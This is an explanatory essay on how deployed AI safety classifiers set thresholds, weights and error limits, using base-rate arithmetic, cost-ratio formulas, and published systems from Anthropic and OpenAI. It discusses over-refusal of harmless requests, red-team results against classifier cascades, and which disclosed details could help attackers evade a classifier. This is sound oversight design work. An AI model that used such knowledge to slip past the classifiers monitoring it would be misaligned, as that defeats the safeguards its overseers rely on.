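# Justifying the thresholds and weights of a deployed safety classifier

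## The numbers that turn a score into a decision

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely an input, output or user is to be harmful, so that a system can act on the score. Companies that run AI chat models use these classifiers to catch, for example, requests for weapons instructions and replies that contain them. Social media platforms score posts in much the same way, and police face-matching software scores pairs of photographs. Medicine has the longest experience of turning scores into decisions. A blood test or memory test gives a number, and a cut-off sorts patients into positive and negative.

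A classifier's score, usually a number between 0 and 1, is only one input to a decision. OpenAI's free moderation service gives developers a score for each of 13 categories of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag, and OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Such a policy needs a threshold, the score at or above which the system acts. It often needs weights, multipliers that set how much each signal counts in a combined number. It may also need an error limit, the maximum rate of some type of error that is acceptable at the chosen threshold. People choose all of these numbers, often without recording their reasons.

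### One exchange, two classifiers

Consider an invented system that guards a chat model. A cheap classifier scores every exchange, meaning a user's message together with the model's reply. If the score is below 0.20, the reply goes out. At 0.20 or above, the system escalates the exchange to a slower, more accurate and more costly classifier, which produces a score of its own. The system then combines the two:

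combined score = 0.4 × cheap classifier's score + 0.6 × costly classifier's score

If the combined score is below 0.70, the system sends the reply. At 0.70 or above, it flags the exchange, which here means it blocks the reply and queues the exchange for a human reviewer.

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the reply names the combinations to avoid. The classifier that uses less compute scores this exchange 0.82, and the one that uses more scores it 0.60. The combined score is 0.688, so the user gets the answer. With equal weights, the combined score would have been 0.71, so the system would have blocked a harmless reply.

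People chose the escalation threshold of 0.20, the flagging threshold of 0.70, the two weights, and an error limit. The operators decided to flag no more than 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges, and they picked 0.70 because it was the lowest threshold that stayed within that limit on a set of labelled examples. If they had wanted to block some exchanges and only review others, they would have needed a third threshold.

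When the first classifier escalates a harmless exchange, the system uses a little more computing, and the user probably never notices. When it passes a harmful one, the second classifier, which takes more computing to run, can't correct the error because it never receives the exchange. If the first classifier escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the system then flags 95% of those, it catches only about 90% overall. Designers therefore tend to set the escalation threshold low. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind at Anthropic, in which a probe (a small classifier that runs on the guarded model's internal activations) escalated about 5.5% of traffic while the system as a whole refused 0.05%.

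Other designs escalate uncertain exchanges instead of suspicious ones. One method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sends an exchange to the more compute-intensive model only if the probe's score falls within a band around its threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses a similar band, extending 0.15 on either side. Developers who use such a band also need to justify its width.

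### A day's traffic

The invented system handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day. The base rate, the share of exchanges that are harmful, is 1 in 10,000, or 100 exchanges a day. The system's recall, the share of harmful exchanges it flags, is 90%, so its false negative rate, the share it misses, is 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges it flags, is 0.1%, exactly at the error limit.

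| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. A reviewer therefore has to open about a dozen flagged exchanges to find one harmful one. Precision is low because the false positive rate, though small, applies to nearly a million harmless exchanges, while the high recall applies to only a hundred harmful ones. Overlooking this difference is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

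With π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through a hypothetical defence against deepfake callers that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. The same defence has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of calls are attacks, 8.3% when 0.1% are, and 0.9% when 0.01% are. Calculating precision from the base rate can also reverse a comparison between classifiers, as it did for the benchmark results in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, a single detector reached a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of several detectors, whose false positive rate was 9.4 times higher, reached 13%.

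*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, shows that at a base rate of 1%, a classifier's recall must be at least 99 times its false positive rate for at least half its flags to be right. At the invented system's base rate of 1 in 10,000, recall must be at least 9,999 times the false positive rate. If recall stays at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.009%.

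These figures matter when judging evidence because developers often test on sets that are half harmful and half harmless, where the invented system would show a precision of 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, avoids relying on such a figure alone by also reporting precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, calculated from the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals for recall and the false positive rate. Ho and colleagues likewise recommend using a range of base rates, since operators rarely know the precise rate.

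Recall and the false positive rate can shift too. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting standard for studies of medical tests, points out that sensitivity (the medical word for recall) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) vary with the setting and the patients tested. A safety classifier will usually have a higher false positive rate on a test set full of deliberately tricky harmless items than on ordinary traffic.

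Published work sometimes confuses the false positive rate with the flag rate, the share of all exchanges that the system flags. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, but Anthropic's summary gives the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are nearly equal when harm is rare (0.109% and 0.1% in the invented system), but they differ greatly when a tenth of the traffic is harmful.

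An 8% precision may still be acceptable, depending on what a flag triggers. Ho and colleagues observe that more false alarms can be justified when a flag prompts a callback before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. In the invented system, a thousand false alarms a day would add to staff workload if each led to a review, but would block legitimate users if each led to a block.

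### Moving the threshold

All those counts belong to a single flagging threshold, 0.70. Here is how the same system might behave at two others:

| Flagging threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% | 1% | 97 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | about 100 | 38% |

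Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and the tradeoff varies across the range. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.70 catches 30 more harmful exchanges and flags about 900 more harmless ones, or about 30 for each additional harmful exchange caught. Lowering it further to 0.50 catches only 7 more and flags nearly 1,300 more harmless exchanges for each. Whether either step is worth taking depends on the cost ratio, which can't be derived from the table. This ratio is the number of false positives that people judge to be as bad as missing one harmful item the system could have stopped.

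Analysts usually show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* traces the name to the Second World War, when radar operators had to pick out targets amid clutter. To draw the curve, an analyst calculates the false positive rate and the recall at every possible threshold, then plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the recall on the vertical. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the system flags nothing, to the top right, where the threshold is zero and the system flags everything. Uninformative scores produce the diagonal between those corners, and the curves of better classifiers bow further above it. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless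 one.

The AUC is a fair summary of how well the scores separate harmful from harmless, but it is a poor guide for choosing a threshold. It does not depend on the base rate, so the deepfake defence above would have the same AUC in all three of its cases. It also averages over thresholds that no operator would use. Every row of the table has a false positive rate of at most 1%, and two classifiers with equal AUCs can differ a great deal in that range.

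The curve also has no single point that is best for everyone. Series and Burns (2025), in *Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs*, explain that a screening test should have high sensitivity so that it misses few cases, while a test that leads to hazardous treatment should have high specificity. When in doubt in a memory clinic, they prefer to delay the diagnosis and reassess the patient. They add that this might change if they had treatments that altered the course of the disease, because delay would then do more harm. The right trade-off can therefore change with the consequences of an error, even if the test and the patients stay the same.

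Published safety classifiers differ widely in how they trade false alarms against missed harm. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of AI content moderators, found that each of four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models did on average. But two of the guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. Guards can miss more when the harm falls outside their documented coverage, and lowering the threshold may do little to catch a kind of harm that a classifier never learned to score.

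### Three meanings of "calibration"

Writers on thresholds use "calibrate" for three separate activities, and "we calibrated the classifier" can mean either of the first two below.

Score calibration is the match between scores and observed frequencies, so about 30% of the items scored 0.3 should be harmful. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes it as an answer to the question of how to interpret predicted probabilities. Calibrating in this sense means adjusting the scores. The invented system needs this adjustment if anyone wants to read its scores as probabilities. If they were true probabilities, at least 70% of the exchanges scored 0.70 or higher would be harmful, but only 8% are. A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. One that gave every exchange the base rate of 0.0001 as its score would be perfectly calibrated but would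 not separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

Threshold calibration moves the cut-off, without changing the scores, until the system reaches a target rate. Cunningham and colleagues use the term this way when they calibrate thresholds to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This sense also best fits OpenAI's warning that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time" as it upgrades the underlying model.

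Expert calibration is how reliable people's stated confidence in their estimates is. It matters when an organisation has no data for a quantity and asks specialists for an estimate and a range. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) defines a well-calibrated expert as one whose intervals contain the true value as often as the expert claims. Organisers check this with calibration questions, to which they know the answers or soon will. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts in April 2020 for ranges with a 75% chance of containing the truth about four outcomes of the pandemic. The ranges contained the eventual figure only 36% to 57% of the time, depending on the question. Laypeople did much worse, at 8% to 20%.

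Checking one expert is harder. Organisers mostly ask fewer than 20 calibration questions, and Dharmarathne and colleagues show that even a modest number gives a weak test. For example, an expert whose 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time will get exactly 8 out of 10 questions right only about 30% of the time.

### What counts as a justification

Several reporting standards already cover the reasons for a threshold. Bossuyt and colleagues require studies of medical tests to define and justify each cut-off, and to separate cut-offs fixed in advance from exploratory ones. This separation matters because a researcher who chooses a cut-off after seeing the results can choose the one that makes the test look best. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the requirement for a rationale in the version for AI-based tests, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy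 studies using artificial intelligence*. In machine learning, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a short document to accompany each trained model, with prompts for the decision thresholds, why the developers chose them, and which errors they prioritized. Its sample card, for a smile detector, lists a threshold of 0.5 and reports that all four error rates at that threshold fall between 0.04 and 0.14. This gives some reason for the threshold, but the card does not explain why similar error rates should be the goal.

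Annex IV of the EU's AI Act (European Commission online text) requires providers of high-risk systems to document key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the relevance of the parameters, and any trade-offs made to comply with the Act. It does not mention thresholds by name, but a flagging threshold is almost certainly a parameter that reflects a trade-off.

These demands suggest that a justification should state the value, the aim it serves, the evidence that it serves that aim, and the alternatives the operators rejected. A justification for the invented system might read as follows. The flagging threshold is 0.70 on the combined score, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The aim is to catch as many harmful exchanges as possible while flagging at most 1 harmless exchange in 1,000. On labelled examples not used in training, the system at this threshold had a recall of 90% and a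 false positive rate of 0.1%. The operators rejected 0.50 because, at the expected base rate, it would flag about 9,000 more harmless exchanges a day to catch 7 more harmful ones. They rejected 0.90 because it would miss 30 more harmful exchanges.

Someone who disagrees with the threshold of 0.70 can now argue that the labelled examples don't resemble real traffic or that the base rate is wrong. But the threshold is derived from the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the statement gives no reason for that limit. The limit needs its own aim, evidence and rejected alternatives.

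## What developers disclose, and why the reasons are often missing

Researchers at Anthropic tuned several safety classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a target similar to the invented system's limit of 1 in 1,000. They published the target and the tuning procedure, but not why 0.1% was the right target. Accounts of real systems are easier to judge if the reader distinguishes between the value of a number, the procedure that produced it, and the reason for the procedure's target.

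### A refusal target of 0.1%

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first two, they set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat. The third was a two-stage cascade, like the invented system. They set its first threshold so that the first classifier, which uses less compute, flagged "the vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards. They set its second threshold so that the second classifier, running alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat. The fourth version is the production system, which has a probe as its first stage.

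| Number | Published value or effect | Published procedure | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second threshold, two-stage cascade | Flags 0.1% of WildChat when running alone | Adjust until the rate reaches 0.1% | None |
| First threshold, two-stage cascade | Sends about 10% of traffic to the second stage | Adjust until it flags the "vast majority" of red-team examples | Escalating is not refusing, so false positives matter less |
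| Production weights | 0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the second classifier | None, though an earlier test favoured near-equal weights | None for 0.55 over 0.50 |
| Production thresholds | Escalate 5.5% of traffic, refuse 0.05% | None | None |

"The vast majority" could mean 90% or 99.5%. If the second stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, the cascade catches 85.5% of all harmful exchanges in the first case and 94.5% in the second.

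Fixing the refusal rate lets researchers compare classifiers. When two refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, the one that lets fewer attacks through is better. But 0.05% or 0.2% would have served that purpose equally well. Cunningham and colleagues come closest to giving a reason when they write that an earlier system's "deployment viability" was limited because it refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computing by 23%. So Anthropic thought 0.38% was too high, at least in combination with the extra computing, but that doesn't explain why it chose 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.03%.

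The target may have been meant to protect users, but it only loosely matched the refusal rates they experienced. The three versions tuned to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of production traffic. WildChat records conversations with ChatGPT, and people may well ask Claude for different things.

The production system's refusal rate was 0.050%. Anthropic's public summary describes this as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third relative to the paper's own reimplementation of that design, which refused 0.073%. Refusals rose by almost 40% relative to the two-stage cascade that came just before, but the production system used about an eighth of the cascade's compute, and red-teamers found serious weaknesses less often. That looks like a good trade to me, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large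 a rise in refusals would have been too large.

The robustness evidence is also weaker than the headline rates suggest. In about 198,000 attempts against the production system, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the cascade and 0.019 for the oldest design. But because the production rate rests on one event, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which covers all the earlier rates. The red-teamers also attacked each system at only one setting, so their results can't show what a stricter or looser threshold would have changed.

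The case for the weights is better. The production system applies them to logits. The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about 4.6 for 0.99. Averaging logits gives a very confident classifier more influence than averaging scores does. If the probe's score is 0.99 and the second classifier's is 0.30, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.68 when applied to the scores, but about 0.90 when applied to the logits and converted back. Copying the weights into a system like the invented one, which averages scores, would therefore be a mistake.

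Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 red-team exchanges from people whose work had not been used in training. For each pair of classifiers, they looked for the weights that gave the lowest rate of successful attacks while holding the refusal rate on WildChat at 0.1%. A probe combined with a small external classifier did much better than either alone, and equal weights were close to the best. This is probably because the two make different mistakes. Their rankings of the exchanges agreed less than those of two external classifiers did.

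The researchers chose the best weight on the same test set they used to report the results, which makes the combination look better than it should. The effect is probably small, since they tuned only one number on thousands of examples and equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones. A larger concern is that the result may not carry over to production, because the experiment used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and the production system guards Sonnet 4.5. Still, "near-equal weights did best in testing, and small changes made little difference" would be a good reason for choosing 0.55 and 0.45. The paper contains most of the evidence for that statement but never connects it to the production weights.

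### Flags without published thresholds

OpenAI's moderation service must use thresholds or equivalent rules to produce its yes-or-no flags, but *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) gives none of them. For each category, it reports only the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A perfect classifier has an area of 1. The areas range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

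Like the AUC, the area summarises performance across every threshold, but the flag uses only one. A developer who relies on the flag for threatening harassment can't tell from an area of 0.637 whether it misses a tenth of threats or half of them, or how many harmless messages it wrongly marks.

Unlike the AUC, this area depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. Random scores produce an area roughly equal to that share, so 0.637 would be impressive if 2% of the test items were threats and poor if half were. The sheet links to public test data but doesn't state the share or number of items in each category. It also gives no confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between threatening harassment (0.637) and self-harm instructions (0.673) is more than noise. The tests date from the model's release in September 2024, 20 months before the sheet.

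OpenAI could argue that developers should choose their own thresholds, because a children's game and a forum for crime writers need different ones and OpenAI knows little about either. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that it had calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood that content falls in a category. If those probabilities were trustworthy, developers could set thresholds by weighing the harm of missing bad content against the harm of flagging acceptable content. But neither document reports how closely the scores match observed frequencies, and many developers will just use the API's flag.

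### The 0.5 default

Some thresholds lack a reason because nobody chose them. Many guard models are language models that answer with a word, "safe" or "unsafe". If *z* stands for the model's raw output for each word, the score is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Software that picks the likelier of the two words flags an item when that word is "unsafe", which happens exactly when the score exceeds 0.5. A developer who never chooses a threshold therefore uses 0.5 by default.

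A threshold of 0.5 minimises the number of errors if the scores are true probabilities, and it is the right choice if false positives and false negatives are also equally bad. Safety classifiers seldom meet either condition. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested the 0.5 default in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high. For two dedicated guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. For Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guard, the threshold made little difference, and it flagged too much at every threshold.

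In the same study, the three models gave ambiguous items very high or very low scores. This may explain why Gemma's threshold mattered so little, since moving a threshold across a range that contains few scores changes few decisions. The pattern is also a reason not to read these scores as probabilities.

The result is good evidence against trusting a threshold of 0.5, but it doesn't support adopting 0.1. Two of the benchmark's three parts contain similar numbers of safe and harmful items, and F1 can favour a different threshold when harm is rare. Suppose a guard has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 2% at a threshold of 0.5, and 85% and 10% at 0.1. On a test set that is half harmful, F1 is 0.74 at 0.5 and 0.87 at 0.1. If only 1% of items are harmful, F1 falls to 0.34 at 0.5 and 0.14 at 0.1. F1 also doesn't account for how much worse an operator considers a missed harmful item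 than a false alarm, so the threshold with the highest F1 at the right base rate may still be wrong for that operator.

Letting users choose the threshold doesn't solve the problem if the options are arbitrary. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), an open-source guard platform, offers "low", "medium" and "high" settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Wang and Li say the mechanism is grounded in probabilistic decision theory, but they don't derive the three values from it. The labels are also confusing, because "high" is set to 0.7 even though Wang and Li explain that higher sensitivity means acting on weaker signs of harm, which requires a lower threshold. An administrator who picked "high" for extra protection could get less protection instead.

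### Strictness described in words

In its 2026 releases, Anthropic did the opposite, giving reasons but few numbers. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other areas. In Anthropic's main apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers flagged requests instead. In the launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8.

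The fallback is part of the justification because it makes a false positive less harmful to the user. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the strict settings on similar grounds, arguing that without them Anthropic would not have released the model at all, and users would have been left with Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to reduce that figure to 1% and then 0.1%, but doesn't derive those targets either. The fallback argument is weaker for some developers, because flagged requests through Anthropic's main programming interface get a refusal by default and developers have to arrange the fallback themselves, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

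Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It had rejected the alternative of holding the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. This verbal explanation includes two elements of a justification, an aim and a rejected alternative, but no estimate of how much risk a somewhat narrower block would have added.

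The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic did this by rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch and then retraining it. This suggests that many of the original blocks happened because the classifier could not yet draw fine distinctions, and that moving a threshold alone would not have fixed the problem.

For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) links a "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity to the model's greater hacking ability. This makes sense, because the threshold should be lower if a missed request can do more harm. But the card gives no unit for the margin, so a reader can't tell whether the extra caution matches the extra danger. Its charts do show some of the downside by comparing how often different models' safeguards block defensive work. The recall chart is less helpful for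 judging the threshold, because Fable 5.1's classifiers reach the top of the scale, and a higher threshold might have done just as well.

### Why the reasons go missing

Developers also inherit thresholds other than the 0.5 default. A team that has published results at 0.1% of WildChat has to use 0.1% again to compare its next system with the last. The team then keeps the number because it is convenient for research, and it can end up in a product without anyone asking whether it suits the users.

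Reasons are also lost when engineers tune thresholds by hand. An engineer lowers a threshold, reads a sample of what the system now flags, decides that too much of it is harmless, and raises the threshold again. The engineer may have judged dozens of borderline cases carefully, but the configuration file records only the final number. A short note listing the values tried and the examples behind the final choice would preserve most of the reasoning.

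Operators base other targets on users' patience or the computing budget. These are legitimate reasons, but operators may hesitate to write them down because they sound less principled than safety. In the invented system, the escalation threshold of 0.20 might be the lowest that the budget allows. If the operator recorded this, a later team would know to revisit the threshold when computing gets cheaper. Otherwise, they might assume that 0.20 marks a boundary between safe and suspicious exchanges, and leave it alone.

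Perhaps the hardest reason to publish is the relative weight a developer gives to false positives and false negatives. Few companies would want to announce how many blocked biology students they consider as bad as one missed request for help with a weapon. The probability and scale of a catastrophe are also very uncertain, so any single figure would look falsely precise. Medicine also has many ad hoc cut-offs, despite its experience with setting them.

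But an operator who declines to state a ratio still implies one by choosing a threshold. If an operator of the invented system considers thresholds of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 and picks 0.70 on the merits, they are acting as if one missed harmful exchange were worse than about 30 false positives and less bad than about 1,300. Publishing that wide range would commit the operator to far less than publishing a single number, but it would still give critics something definite to dispute.

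### How much secrecy is necessary

Developers also have a respectable reason to withhold material, since attackers read their documents, but security is not their only reason. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public version of a longer internal document. By its own account, it leaves out information that could help attackers, but also proprietary company information and preliminary analyses, which are not security grounds for withholding.

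Whether that argument applies depends on what an attacker could do with the information. The reason for limiting false positives to 1 in 1,000 concerns harmless traffic and would not show an attacker which harmful requests get through. The same is true of a cost ratio. Anthropic's paper already gives the 0.1% target, the production weights, the type of model used at each stage and the share of traffic escalated. If the company has a reason for choosing 0.1%, adding it seems unlikely to help anyone evade the system.

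Whether to disclose exact thresholds is harder to decide. A user who can't see the scores gains little from learning that the threshold is 0.70, because they still can't tell how close a given message came to it. Developers who see both scores and flags, as in OpenAI's service, can already narrow down a fixed threshold by comparing the highest unflagged score with the lowest flagged one. Secrecy matters more when users can measure for themselves the quantity the threshold applies to. For instance, if an operator suspends accounts after a certain number of flags, publishing that number would let abusers stop just before suspension.

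The most sensitive material is the detailed evidence of failure. A list of harmful exchanges that the classifier missed would be a guide to getting past it, and recall broken down by narrow topic would show where to try. An auditor needs some of this material, since an overall recall of 90% could hide a topic where the system catches almost nothing. For the invented system, a reasonable division might be:

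| Part of the justification | Audience | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Aim, error limit and the reason for it | Public | Concerns harmless traffic and the operator's priorities |
| Range for the cost ratio | Public | Shows priorities, not gaps in detection |
| Overall recall and false positive rate, with intervals | Usually public | Shows how often the system fails, but not where |
| Exact thresholds and weights | Public if users can't observe the quantity, otherwise auditor | Helps evasion mainly when users can track their own position |
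| Recall by narrow topic | Auditor | Points to weak spots |
| Labelled harmful examples and misses | Auditor, under security controls | Could help evasion or contain dangerous information |

The division is imperfect because details that are harmless separately can be useful to an attacker together, and a published recall figure might encourage a determined attacker to keep trying. An operator worried about a specific item can withhold it and still disclose that it exists. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report does this in its contents list, where one entry reads "Appendix redacted". A threshold record could likewise leave the value blank but give the aim, the procedure and the reason for the target.

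Developers can show withheld material to outsiders. The evaluation organisation METR assessed part of that Risk Report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For this review, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust. The review concerned AI systems that automate research, not classifier thresholds, but the same arrangement would work for a calibration set or a table of misses.

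Such access still depends on someone asking for it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in governing the company, can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

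## Deriving a threshold from the costs of errors

An operator who can say how bad each kind of error is can calculate a threshold instead of inheriting one or tuning it by hand. The algebra is short and uncontroversial, but people argue about how bad each error is.

### The rule

Suppose a classifier gives an exchange a score *p*, and the score is a true probability. The system can block the exchange or allow it, and either choice may turn out right or wrong. Each of the four outcomes has a cost, which could be money, wasted time or injury:

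| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Block | $C_{TP}$ (true positive) | $C_{FP}$ (false positive) |
| Allow | $C_{FN}$ (false negative) | $C_{TN}$ (true negative) |

The expected cost of blocking is $p\,C_{TP} + (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and the expected cost of allowing is $p\,C_{FN} + (1-p)\,C_{TN}$. Blocking is better when its expected cost is lower, which after rearranging means

$$(1-p)(C_{FP} - C_{TN}) < p\,(C_{FN} - C_{TP})$$

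On the left is the chance that the exchange is harmless, times the extra cost of blocking it. On the right is the chance that it is harmful, times the harm that blocking would prevent. The threshold *t* is the probability at which the two sides are equal:

$$t = \frac{C_{FP} - C_{TN}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN} - C_{TP} - C_{TN}}$$

As Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out, the four costs affect the decision through only one number. That number can be the cost ratio, *k*:

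$$t = \frac{1}{1+k}, \qquad k = \frac{C_{FN} - C_{TP}}{C_{FP} - C_{TN}}$$

If a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, the system should block anything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful.

The cost of a true positive is rarely zero, because a blocked user may reword the request or find the answer in a textbook. If blocking prevents no harm at all, $C_{FN}$ equals $C_{TP}$, the threshold rises to 1, and there is no reason to block anything.

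Elkan also warns against measuring the costs from different starting points. If an operator enters 100 for a missed attack and −100 for a stopped one to represent the same harm, the operator counts that harm twice. With a false positive cost of 1, this mistake lowers the threshold from about 1% to about 0.5%.

If the costs of errors differ from item to item, the threshold should too. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs $20 and forgoes a 2% fee. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%.

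If the system can also send an exchange to a human reviewer, it needs two thresholds. *Fragility-aware Classification* derives them for medical decisions, assuming that each review has a fixed cost and that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose a miss costs 100, a false positive 1, a review 0.2, and correct decisions nothing. Allowing has a lower expected cost than reviewing when the probability that the exchange is harmful is below 0.2/100, or 0.2%. Blocking has a lower expected cost than reviewing when that probability is above 1 − 0.2/1, or 80%. Everything in between should go to a reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes, which adds to the expected cost of a review and narrows the range that should go to them.

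### An ovarian cancer model

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the rule to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure cost as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. A missed cancer costs 95, because doctors diagnose it late and the patient may not reach a specialist surgeon. A detected cancer costs 15, because some patients do badly even with prompt treatment. Operating on a benign tumour costs 5, for surgical complications, and correctly leaving one alone costs 0. The threshold is therefore

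$$t = \frac{5 - 0}{5 + 95 - 15 - 0} = \frac{5}{85} \approx 6\%$$

Wynants and colleagues compare this with two thresholds that ignore these costs. One minimises the number of misclassified patients, and the other equals the prevalence (base rate) of cancer in the data. The last two columns below show their results applied to 1,000 patients, 41% of whom have cancer.

| Threshold | Basis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | Benign tumours flagged |
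|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Lowest expected cost | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 |
| 31% | Fewest misclassifications | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 |
| 41% | Prevalence | 83% | 88% | 70 | 71 |

The 6% threshold produces the most errors in total, but most of them are the less serious kind. Given the stated harm from each kind of error, errors lead to about 18 deaths or severe illnesses per 1,000 patients at 6%, compared with 44 at 31% and 59 at 41%.

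The cost of 95 is a rough estimate, but the case for a low threshold doesn't require it to be exact. The rule would give a threshold of 31% only if a missed cancer cost about 26, which is not much more than the cost of a detected one.

Doctors still disagree about the right threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, report that experts often recommend a 10% threshold for using ADNEX to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% would accept up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated with advanced surgery, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%.

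The formula can give the wrong threshold when scores are not true probabilities, as the same study shows. Among 894 patients, there were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted. With a cost ratio of 9, the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but the lowest-cost threshold on the model's scores was 6%.

### Reading the cost ratio from a threshold

The formula also works backwards. A threshold *t* on calibrated scores implies a cost ratio of

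$$k = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 means considering a false positive and a missed case equally bad, while a threshold of 0.01 means accepting up to 99 false positives for each harmful item stopped. Expressing thresholds this way gives people a concrete tradeoff to debate. For example, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* sets a range of 0.05 to 0.30 for referring a sample to an expert, and explains that a missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals at 0.05 and about 2.33 at 0.30.

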